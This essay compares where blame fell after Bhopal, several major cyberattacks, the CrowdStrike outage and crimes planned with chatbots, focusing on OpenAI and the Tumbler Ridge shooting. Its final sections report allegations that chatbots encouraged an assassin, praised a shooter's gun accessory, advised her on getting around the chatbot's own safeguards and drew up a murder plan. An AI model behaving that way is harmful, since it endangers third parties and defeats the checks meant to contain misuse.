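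Union Carbide moved towards the sabotage theory gradually. In March 1985 its investigators said they could hardly explain how so much water had entered the tank. Someone might have connected a water hose by mistake, but even that seemed unlikely, because the connections were colour-coded and of different sizes. The chairman, Warren Anderson, said "I can't impute malice here at all", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. Later that year another executive, Jackson Browning, said the company had "all but ruled out anything but a deliberate act", according to a press report reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education. The company's consultants eventually argued that a disgruntled employee had attached a hose directly to the tank.

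The main rival explanation is that water ran through faulty valves into the tank while workers were washing out pipes. The consultants objected that the water pressure was too low and that closed valves were in the way. When investigators drilled into the lowest point of the connecting pipe two months after the accident, they found no water. Defenders of the washing theory reply that nobody knows which valves the workers had opened, and that the violent reaction could have driven the water out of the pipe. The physical evidence therefore gives the sabotage theory some support but does not prove it.

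Indian investigators rejected the theory that the Bhopal accident was sabotage. A scientific report submitted to parliament blamed the plant's design and poor safety precautions, and the accompanying press release called the theory "obviously an afterthought". No court has ever tried anyone for sabotage. The Journal of Petroleum Technology published an article arguing that the whole truth will never come out, partly because vested interests interfered with the investigation.

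Sabotage would explain only how the water got into the tank. The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* reports that the state government accused Union Carbide of storing "dangerously large quantities" of the chemical. The refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank cool had been off for months, and the flare tower meant to burn escaping gas was out of service. Browning admitted that the plant had been breaking safety rules since July 1984. A resentful worker with a hose might have ruined a batch of chemicals, but thousands of people died because the plant stored so much of the chemical without adequate means to contain it.

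A company has good reasons to blame a disaster on an attack rather than an accident. If most people, and sometimes a judge, see a deliberate act as breaking the chain of causes, the company may escape some of the blame and the damages. An attack also casts less doubt on its other factories. Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia, where residents would have been more alarmed by a design fault than by one angry worker in India. These motives don't show that the company invented the sabotage theory, but they are a reason to want stronger evidence than its own consultants provided.

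After Bhopal, Union Carbide could not appear to be a fellow victim, as Johnson & Johnson had after the Tylenol poisonings two years earlier. The Tylenol poisoner tampered with bottles in shops, outside the maker's control. The Bhopal tank was inside Union Carbide's own plant, and anyone who stores a deadly gas beside a city should expect that a worker will some day make a mistake or bear a grudge.

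### The laws after Bhopal and their limits

India's first new law after the Bhopal disaster, in 1985, gave the government the sole right to claim compensation for the victims. The government demanded more than $3 billion and settled for $470 million in 1989. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven Indian officials of the local company of causing death by negligence, but they got bail at once. Bhopal Medical Appeal, a charity that campaigns for the survivors, reports in *History of the Criminal Case Outstanding Against Union Carbide* that none of the foreign defendants ever appeared in court.

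The Environment (Protection) Act of 1986 let the central government set pollution standards and close dangerous plants. Amendments to the factory law in 1987 required companies to tell workers and nearby residents about hazards. A 1991 law required owners of hazardous businesses to carry insurance and pay victims without proof of fault, though it set the payment for a death at only 25,000 rupees. Enforcement has been weak. In 2020 a gas leak killed about a dozen people at a Visakhapatnam plastics plant that had operated for years without the required environmental clearance.

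The United States acted after a second leak, at Union Carbide's plant at Institute in August 1985, sent more than 100 people to hospital. A federal law of 1986 required companies to tell local emergency planners and the public which hazardous chemicals they stored and released, but did not require them to store less. In 1990 Congress ordered rules on preventing chemical accidents and created the Chemical Safety Board, which did not begin work until 1998. These laws have lasted, but they left out some obvious dangers, including the ammonium nitrate that exploded in West, Texas.

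The United States did not ban methyl isocyanate either. The Institute plant, under a later owner, went on making it until about 2011, roughly a quarter of a century after Bhopal, and stopped only after an explosion there in 2008 had killed two workers and renewed the alarm. Germany, by contrast, shut eight reactors within months of an accident in Japan that caused no deaths from acute radiation sickness.

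### What makes concern about an accident last

The number of deaths cannot explain that difference. Part of the explanation is that people who blamed Union Carbide for cutting corners could believe that a better company would run such a plant safely, much as people who blame a murderer can keep trusting the product he used. The victims were also mostly poor people in India, with little influence on American law. After the reactor accidents, people in rich countries thought about the plants near their own homes.

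An accident therefore seems most likely to leave lasting concern about a technology when people believe the same thing could happen to them and no single culprit seems responsible. Concern is also more likely to last if the harm lingers, as fallout does, and if people no longer trust officials to tell them the danger is over. Italian and German politicians could also act on concern about nuclear power fairly easily, because a few large plants supplied electricity that other sources could replace. Chemical plants make thousands of different products, so even a frightened public would have had trouble deciding what to abolish.

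Attacks often meet the first condition, that people expect a repetition, because the attacker or an imitator can strike again. Most accidents give people no reason to expect another. But when one does, as Chernobyl did, concern can last at least as long as after an attack. No terrorist has caused a comparable release from a reactor, so nobody knows whether concern would have lasted even longer if the release had been deliberate.

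## Where blame fell after WannaCry, NotPetya, SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

Union Carbide struggled to persuade people that a saboteur had caused the Bhopal leak, whereas everyone accepts that the victim of a large cyberattack was attacked. Even so, auditors, regulators and courts have spent years asking why the victims and their suppliers were so easy to attack.

| Attack | Scale | Time until the US government named a culprit | What followed |
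|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries | Seven months (North Korea) | A critical audit of England's health service |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion in damage worldwide | Nearly eight months (Russia's military) | Lawsuits over whether insurers had to pay |
| SolarWinds, discovered December 2020 | About 18,000 customers installed a tampered update | Four months (Russia's foreign intelligence service) | An order on software security and a securities case |
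| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Five-day shutdown of the largest US fuel pipeline | Three days (a criminal gang, DarkSide) | Pipeline security directives and a reporting law |

### WannaCry and the hospitals that had not updated

WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer's files until the owner pays. It spread around the world on 12 May 2017, until a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in it that evening. England's National Health Service (NHS) was badly affected, though it was not a particular target. *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found disruption in at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five areas had to send some emergency patients to other hospitals.

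Nobody knew at first who was behind WannaCry, and the early argument was mostly about who had left computers vulnerable. The attack spread so fast because it used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Two days after the attack, in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for hoarding software flaws instead of reporting them. He compared the theft to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". He accepted that Microsoft had the "first responsibility" for security, but pointed out that it had released a fix in March and that customers who don't update their systems can't protect themselves.

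Some security experts also blamed Microsoft for doing too little to fix older versions of Windows, which many hospitals still used (Fortune, 2017). But those versions accounted for only a small part of the damage to the NHS. The auditors found that most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and that nobody had installed the March update on them.

The head of the National Audit Office said after the audit that the health department and the NHS needed to "get their act together". In 2014 the government had told trusts to plan their move away from the outdated Windows XP, and in March and April 2017 the NHS's technology agency had sent urgent alerts about the flaw that WannaCry later exploited. But the department had no formal way of checking whether trusts followed such advice. The technology agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack.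 All of them had failed, but the agency had no power to make them improve.

Britain's security minister, Ben Wallace, blamed North Korea for WannaCry on the day the audit came out, according to The Washington Times (2017). The commentators quoted in SC Media's *Wannacry* disagreed about whether North Korea was behind the attack, but agreed that the NHS had ignored good advice. This suggests that, at least among specialists, Wallace's announcement did not make the hospitals' failings seem less important, although it should have if people stop looking for causes when they reach a deliberate act.

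The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December. At the press conference, the president's homeland security adviser, Thomas Bossert, said the NSA was "not at all" at fault, according to CyberScoop's *White House defends NSA, thanks Microsoft, Facebook for countering North Korean hackers*. He conceded that the government needed to protect its tools better, and said it had become more open about how it decides which flaws to keep secret. When a foreign enemy uses a tool that a government has lost, that government has an obvious interest in directing attention to the enemy.

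In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry, which had attacked Windows computers, though they had little hope of arresting him. Britain promised £150 million over three years for NHS cybersecurity and signed a deal with Microsoft to upgrade the service's computers to Windows 10.

### NotPetya and the price of naming a state

NotPetya appeared in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry. The attackers had hidden it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread partly by using the same stolen NSA tool as WannaCry. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. At the drug company Merck, it infected 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000 (PropertyCasualty360, 2023). The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

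Ukraine accused Russia of the NotPetya attack within days. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Merck, which said it had lost about $1.4 billion, had its most important legal dispute with its own insurers. Its property insurance excluded damage from "hostile or warlike" action by a government (Carrier Management, 2023). If the insurers could persuade a court that NotPetya was such an action, Merck would have to bear the loss itself.

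Merck sued more than 30 insurers in 2018 and won in a New Jersey trial court in December 2021, according to Covington (2023), the law firm that represented it. An appeals court upheld the decision on 1 May 2023, when eight insurers were still disputing about $699 million. The judges said the war exclusion would apply only if they stretched the word "hostile" to "its outer limit" (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*). They held that the exclusion required military action, so an attack on a civilian company's computers did not qualify, whether a government or a private criminal carried it out. The remaining insurers settled on confidential terms in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack (Insurance Journal, 2024, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*).

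The ruling did not settle the matter for later victims. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) calls it the first appellate decision on whether a war exclusion covers a state-sponsored cyberattack, and warns companies that insurers were already proposing new exclusions. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had told its members in 2022 to exclude serious state-backed attacks from new cyber policies. Insurers have good reason to do so, because a single attack like NotPetya can damage thousands of customers at once. But under some of these clauses, a company's compensation may depend on whom a government blames, so a victim may be better off if the attack is attributed to a criminal gang than to a state.

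### SolarWinds as victim and defendant

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes software that large organisations use to manage their computer networks. In 2020 attackers hid code in one of its updates. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers then broke further into the networks of nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. They were after information, so most people noticed no disruption.

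A security company discovered the SolarWinds intrusion in December 2020. Suderman (2021), in *Cyberattacks concerning to most in US*, recalls that President Trump contradicted his secretary of state by suggesting, without evidence, that China might be responsible. Intelligence agencies called the attack "likely Russian in origin" in early January, and in April the Biden administration formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions.

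On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed an order on the security of software that the government buys. Federal suppliers would have to follow secure development practices and confirm that they had. Agencies would have to install software to detect intrusions on their computers. Biden also created a board of officials and private experts to investigate major attacks, much as accident investigators examine plane crashes, and told it to start with SolarWinds.

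Much of this has since lapsed or weakened. The board investigated other incidents but never SolarWinds, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A year later the White House budget office withdrew the common requirement for suppliers to vouch for their software, leaving agencies to decide what to ask for. The order dealt with the government's own purchases and needed no vote in Congress, so it was quick to write and a later administration could easily undo parts of it.

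At a congressional hearing in February 2021, SolarWinds executives blamed an intern for the password "solarwinds123", which had been visible on the internet. Investigators did not establish that the attackers had used it, but the story was embarrassing and easy to understand. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about how good the company's security was.

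A judge threw out most of the SEC's case in July 2024. A year later the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, but the settlement never materialised, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped what was left, permanently and with almost no conditions. It described the decision as an exercise of "its discretion" (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, SEC, 2025). The agency's new leadership after the 2024 election probably contributed to the decision, but the judge's ruling had already made the case much weaker.

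Many security managers had opposed the lawsuit. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that they feared regulators would use honest internal warnings as evidence, and that staff would then stop writing them down. This is a serious objection to punishing a company that has suffered an attack. Without the threat of punishment, though, a company could describe its defences however it liked and, after a break-in, excuse itself by saying the attacker was Russian intelligence.

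### Colonial Pipeline and the rules on the victims

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 the company found ransomware on its business computers and shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and many petrol stations ran dry. On 10 May the FBI blamed the attack on DarkSide, a gang believed to operate from Russia or nearby. Colonial had already paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it.

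The gang had used a stolen password to get in through an old account that had no second login check. In 2022 the federal pipeline safety agency proposed fining Colonial almost $1 million, partly because it had not prepared properly to restart and run the pipeline by hand. That failing would have mattered just as much if a storm or a faulty server had caused the shutdown.

Until then, pipeline companies had faced no compulsory cybersecurity rules, a gap that the National Security Archive (2021), a research group in Washington, says the attack exposed. Within three weeks, the TSA, which is responsible for pipelines as well as airports, issued an emergency directive telling pipeline companies to report attacks and appoint someone to deal with the government. In July it issued a second directive requiring specific protections. The FDA had acted about as quickly after the Tylenol murders, and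 both agencies could do so because they already had the legal power to act.

The directives have lasted, although the TSA meant them to be temporary. The TSA renewed and strengthened the second one in July 2024, according to a Department of Homeland Security notice. The version that took effect in May 2025 requires companies to identify their critical systems, separate their networks, control access and watch for intruders, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), an information sheet from the security firm Dragos. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* describes the requirements as still current in early 2026.

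A broader rule has taken much longer. In March 2022, ten months after the attack on Colonial, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks. Companies that run critical services such as power and water will have to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a serious attack within 72 hours, and about a ransom payment within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) connects the law with SolarWinds and Colonial, and with fears of Russian cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine. The invasion began less than three weeks before Biden signed the law, so the law can't be attributed to the two earlier attacks alone.

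The reporting duty depends on a detailed rule that CISA had still not issued by November 2026, so more than five years after the Colonial Pipeline attack, most companies could still choose whether to tell CISA they had been attacked. Mascellino (2026) traces the delay in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA published a draft in April 2024, and many companies and trade groups asked for it to cover fewer organisations, require less paperwork and fit better with other agencies' rules. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025. A lapse in the department's funding then postponed meetings with industry (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026.

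This delay resembles that of the ammonium nitrate rule, which the same department has left unfinished since 2011. In both cases Congress agreed that action was needed but left the department to decide which businesses would bear the burden. Work on the reporting rule has at least continued, perhaps because new cyberattacks keep happening.

### Whom the public blames

Gallup's *Cyberterrorism, Iran's Nuclear Gains Concern Americans Most* (2024) reports that 73% of Americans called cyberterrorism a critical threat to the country's vital interests in 2016, 81% in 2018, 84% in 2023 and 79% in 2024, when it ranked first among 13 possible threats. WannaCry and NotPetya may have contributed to the rise between 2016 and 2018, but so may Russia's hacking during the 2016 election.

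*The World Is Increasingly Wary of the U.S* (Dobush, 2019) reports that a 2018 Pew survey of 26 countries also found growing fear of cyberattacks from other countries. In four of the countries surveyed, including Japan and the United States, people named such attacks as a top threat more often than anything else on the list, according to Time. Pew Research Center's 2025 report compared worry about five other threats, including false information online and terrorism, so it can't show whether fear of cyberattacks has lasted.

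These polls are weak evidence about blame because the pollsters had already attributed the threat to attackers in their questions. Pew asked about attacks "from other countries", and Gallup defined cyberterrorism as using computers to cause disruption or fear. Respondents mainly angry with careless companies had no way to say so.

The most detailed poll, AP-NORC (2021), asked in September 2021, four months after the Colonial attack, how big a threat various groups posed to the US government's cybersecurity. Of those polled, 73% called China a big threat, 72% Russia, 53% groups with no government ties, and 44% individuals acting alone. People were more worried about foreign governments than about gangs, even though a gang had caused the fuel shortage. But the question was about the government's computers, which foreign spies have more reason to attack than extortionists do. The list also left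 out software makers and organisations with poor security.

Two-thirds of the people in that poll were very or extremely concerned about hacking, and about nine in ten were at least somewhat concerned. Mentioning AI does not seem to raise concern much. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reported that 85% of people surveyed in the summer of 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about cyberattacks that use AI, and 58% were very or extremely concerned. The wording and samples of the two surveys differ too much for the small gaps to mean anything. Concern was also already so high in 2021 that it had little room to increase.

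### Whether people turned against software

None of the four attacks produced anything like the movement against nuclear power. No government tried to take hospitals or pipelines off computer networks for good, and the usual remedy was newer and additional software. In November 2017, a few months after WannaCry and NotPetya, a US Commerce Department survey found that 33% of online households had avoided some online activity because of worries about privacy or security, down from 45% in 2015. The survey was not about these attacks, but it is evidence against a general retreat from the internet.

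Even SolarWinds survived the attack on it. Its share price fell sharply, but it kept enough customers that an investment firm bought it for $4.4 billion in 2025. Replacing a program that runs across a whole network is expensive, so customers may have stayed without forgiving the company. They may also have reasoned that Russian intelligence could have broken into a competitor just as easily.

People have avoided some software because of where it comes from. In September 2017 the US government ordered its agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Moscow security company, and in 2024 it banned their sale in the United States. Officials worried about what the Russian state might do through the company. They told people to switch to another firm's programs, so they evidently didn't think security software itself was the danger.

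Software, like trucks, has too many lawful uses to ban. Its makers can also fix a flaw and announce that the danger has passed, which no one could do with the fallout from Chernobyl. Lawmakers who want to regulate software therefore try to make it safer. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of software and connected devices to build in security and to fix flaws after the sale, with most of the duties due to apply from December 2027. The European Commission cited WannaCry when it proposed the law, making this the clearest case of one of these attacks leading to general rules for software makers.

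### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike sells the kind of monitoring software that Biden had told federal agencies to install after SolarWinds. Such software needs deep access to a computer to catch intruders, so a mistake in it can stop the whole machine. Most of the affected customers were private companies that had bought the software for their own protection, so Biden's order did not cause the outage. But a defence against attackers had become a source of accidents, as the new biodefence laboratories did after the anthrax letters.

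Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that CrowdStrike's update caused $5.4 billion in direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. That is about half the usual estimate for NotPetya, but the NotPetya estimate covers companies of every size worldwide, so the two events may have cost similar amounts. CrowdStrike's update disabled far more computers than NotPetya did at any of its known victims, but it did not destroy their files. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of the affected machines were running again within a week.

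The CrowdStrike outage left the front pages quickly. Two days after it, Biden withdrew from the presidential election, which would have displaced almost any story about computers. CrowdStrike was in the news again in September, when one of its executives apologised to Congress, and in October, when Delta Air Lines sued it. NotPetya was in the news repeatedly for more than six years, as governments blamed Russia, prosecutors charged the officers and judges ruled on Merck's insurance claim. These dates show only when there was something to report, and a count of articles would be a better measure of coverage. Most of the later NotPetya stories were for readers interested in security or insurance, so they are weak evidence that the general public stayed worried.

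Congress passed no law in response to the outage, but it had not passed one after NotPetya either. Microsoft began to redesign Windows so that security programs could work without such deep access, which reduces the danger from both tampered and faulty updates. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value within weeks but had recovered by early 2025. The company kept about 97% of its customers.

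CrowdStrike explained the fault on the first day and said it was not a cyberattack. Fear should fade sooner after such a short investigation, as it did in Burns and Slovic's simulation. People also have little to worry about once their computers work again, even if CrowdStrike could make another mistake.

The two events also led to different lawsuits. Merck fought a long case against its insurers, whereas Delta, which had cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike, whose software had failed. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of Delta's claims proceed. Even with no attacker to accuse, fault was disputed, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft both argued that Delta's own systems were to blame for its slow recovery, since other airlines were flying normally much sooner. Merck would have had a poor case against Microsoft, which had released a fix for the flaw that the stolen NSA tool exploited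 more than three months before NotPetya. CrowdStrike, by contrast, had sent out the faulty update itself.

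## Crimes and attacks planned with chatbots or made with image generators

A company that runs a chatbot usually keeps a record of what each user typed and how the program replied, and its staff may have read part of that record before a crime. Microsoft could not have watched the NotPetya attackers in this way. The difference hardly mattered to the public for several years, until a teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned the killer's account months earlier but had not told the police.

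| Case | Victims killed | Alleged part of the chatbot | Main object of blame in the first weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle break-in, December 2021 | None | Encouragement | The intruder |
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | None | Information | The soldier who caused it |
| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | 2 | Information and encouragement | The gunman |
| Palm Springs bombing, May 2025 | None | Information | The bomber and his supplier |
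| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February 2026 | 8 | Advice and encouragement | The killer, then OpenAI |

### The cases before Tumbler Ridge

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on Replika, an app that simulates a friend or partner. When he wrote that he was an assassin, the program replied that it was impressed. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, after hearing that he had been psychotic. The messages were reported in the news and prompted some warnings about companion apps. But the court was sentencing a dangerous and very ill young man and had no reason to consider what the app's maker should have done.

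On 1 January 2025, a soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. Six days later, the local sheriff announced that the soldier had used ChatGPT in his planning, and called this a "game-changer". In Slovic's terms, he gave the case a high signal value. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had provided information that was already public and had warned against illegal activity. Most of the discussion was about the soldier's state of mind and a possible connection with the truck attack in New Orleans a few hours earlier, and interest in ChatGPT's role soon passed.

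In May 2025 a man blew up his car and himself outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people. The authorities said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives, and they charged a man in Washington State with sending him ammonium nitrate. The bombing did not speed up work on the unfinished US rule on sales of that chemical.

A student killed two people and injured six others in a shooting at Florida State University a month before the Palm Springs bombing. At first people asked how he had got a handgun that belonged to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. The argument about ChatGPT's part in the shooting came much later. In April 2026, a year after the shooting and two months after Tumbler Ridge, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and said that prosecutors would charge a person with murder for giving the same answers as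 ChatGPT. Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued the company and more than a dozen of its affiliates for damages in August.

That delay may have occurred because Tumbler Ridge changed how people saw the earlier shooting, or because lawyers and prosecutors needed a year to obtain and study the conversations. Probably both are true, since prosecutors would have been less interested in the conversations in 2025, when few people thought of a chatbot's maker as a possible culprit.

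These early reactions fit Hart and Honoré's idea of a deliberate act as a stopping point, but there is a simpler explanation. Of the four attacks, one killed nobody and two killed only the attacker. With so little harm done, people had less reason to ask who else might have prevented it. The Las Vegas and Palm Springs attackers also seem to have wanted facts, which they could have found elsewhere, so it was easy to see the chatbot as a faster way to look things up.

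### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge killer

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant before shooting herself. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

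Sixteen days later, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account despite a system meant to detect banned users who return.

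Dupré cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI debated whether to warn the police about the shooter's descriptions of mass violence, and that its leaders decided against it. British Columbia, where the shooting happened, claims that staff recommended telling the police and the leadership overruled them, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

Canadian politicians reacted more to this than to what ChatGPT had written, most of which was still unknown. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI had had a chance to prevent the killings and that companies should not make such decisions alone, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, met the company's leaders on 24 February and complained that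 they had brought no substantial new safety measures. The justice minister threatened to regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not change its practices.

In a letter two days after the meeting, O'Leary said OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who came back, and keep revising its criteria for referrals. It had already loosened them some months earlier, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company would consider a threat serious. O'Leary added that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The admission was honest but damaging, because it implied that a different rule, applied to the same information, would have led to a warning. In the spring the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted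 the police.

Nobody knows whether a warning would have saved anyone. Police had already visited the family's home because of Van Rootselaar's mental health, and had once taken guns from it and later returned them. They might have treated a report from OpenAI as one more worrying sign about a person they knew, or it might finally have made them act. The authorities are still examining her access to weapons and the mental health care she received. Some people blamed the government as well as OpenAI, with good reason. But OpenAI was easier to blame, because it had read her violent fantasies and not reported them, while police and doctors deal with many troubled teenagers.

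### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

Families of the dead and of one badly injured girl filed seven suits in California in April 2026. On 2 September teachers, students and others who survived the attack filed 30 more. By early September OpenAI faced more than 50 suits from people who say that ChatGPT contributed to psychological harm, injury or death. Because 37 of those suits concern this one shooting, there were far fewer separate incidents than suits. British Columbia sued on 21 September, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

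The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of knowing about the danger and failing to warn anyone, and they also claim that ChatGPT itself helped the killer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) quotes the victims' claim that the company made a "conscious decision" not to tell the police. Their lawyer Jay Edelson also argues that using the chatbot was quite unlike searching Google for a place to buy a gun, because the program took part in a conversation. OpenAI will have to report more users if the first accusation succeeds, and change how the chatbot answers them if the second does.

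OpenAI has defended itself differently in the two shootings. In a Florida case, it told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is much harder for OpenAI to claim that it could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, where its own reviewers had discussed the account. There the company first argued that the cases belonged in Canadian courts. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported that OpenAI wrote that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. OpenAI was making a legal argument about where to hold the trial, but it also drew attention to other institutions that might have prevented the killings.

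On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. It also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively from the conversations.

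Those figures suggest that OpenAI's safeguards often worked, so it would be unfair to judge the program only by its worst replies. But each of the 1,800 refusals to one user was also a sign that something might be wrong. Refusals are automatic, and company staff may not have seen most of them, but a jury might still wonder why so many did not prompt a review.

Other plaintiffs have begun to focus on the chatbot's design. In a November 2026 suit, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan for her to kill him and escape punishment. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports the accusation that OpenAI prioritizes user engagement over safety. None of these claims has yet reached a verdict on whether the company is liable.

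### Whether a chatbot company should have to warn the police

The closest legal model is the duty of psychotherapists. Since a California case in the 1970s, courts in many American states have held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The duty depends on a "special relationship" between therapist and patient, which OpenAI says it does not have with its users. The law professor Bryan Choi, quoted in Kitson (2026), *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, agrees that this makes it difficult to hold the company liable under current law.

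The dispute is about whether OpenAI was, in Hart and Honoré's terms, like a watchman who left a door unlocked or like a stranger who walked past it. The company had taken on part of a watchman's job by scanning conversations for threats and having people review them. But it did so voluntarily, and a law that punished it for noticing a threat might reward competitors that never looked. Security managers raised a similar objection to the SolarWinds lawsuit. Requiring companies to both monitor and report would remove the incentive not to look, but it would also force them to monitor all their users.

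Several of Kitson's other experts object to that. Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer, argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Chinmayi Sharma, another law professor, points out that therapists have training, licences and strict legal standards for judging threats, all of which AI companies lack. Sharma also fears that monitoring software would unfairly flag minority groups. michaelgeist.ca (2026), the website of the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, also warns that making companies report what users write in private creates risks of its own. People in distress might stop confiding in chatbots, and some would lose the advice to seek help that Van Rootselaar received hundreds of times.

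Planned attacks are hard to identify from conversations because violent writing is common and mass murder is extremely rare. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist working out a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. If a company's reviewers flagged 10,000 users for violent conversations and ten of them were preparing an attack, reporting them all would give the police 9,990 false alarms. The FDA also had to sort through many false reports after the Tylenol murders, but it could test a capsule for cyanide, whereas no such test exists for intent.

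Barez thinks companies could do better by looking for patterns across many conversations. That seems right, and it answers part of the objection in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI's software had already picked the attacker's account out of hundreds of millions of users, and people had read some of her conversations. But the company set its threshold for calling the police too high, by its own later standard, and then lost track of her.

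### What chat logs change

A chatbot company can print out an attacker's whole conversation with its product, while a dealer who sold fertiliser to a bomber may only remember a nervous customer. Investigators have used search histories as evidence for years, but those show what a suspect wanted to know and little about how anyone responded. A chat log shows everything the chatbot contributed, including any praise or sympathy. It also shows that the company had the information before the crime, and sometimes that an employee had seen it. That makes the company look like a witness who stayed silent, and people judge such a witness much more harshly than the maker of a truck used in an attack.

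The Tumbler Ridge logs seem to have shifted attention from OpenAI's silence to the chatbot itself. The public knew little about their contents until September 2026, as Dupré notes in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026). Mother Jones then published two articles about them. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the magazine reported that ChatGPT had praised a gun accessory Van Rootselaar had made and advised her on getting around its own safeguards. Both these details and OpenAI's count of refusals are selections from very long records, and the magazine relied partly on unnamed sources.

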